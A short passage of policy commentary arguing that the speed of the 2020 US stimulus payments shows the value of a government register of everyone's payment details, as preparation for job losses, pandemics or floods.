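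The American payments of 2020 were fast because the tax office already had many people's bank details, but people who did not file tax returns often waited longer. A government that is unsure how quickly jobs will disappear could build a register of everyone's payment details now. It would cost little compared with any of these programmes and would also be useful in a pandemic or a flood.
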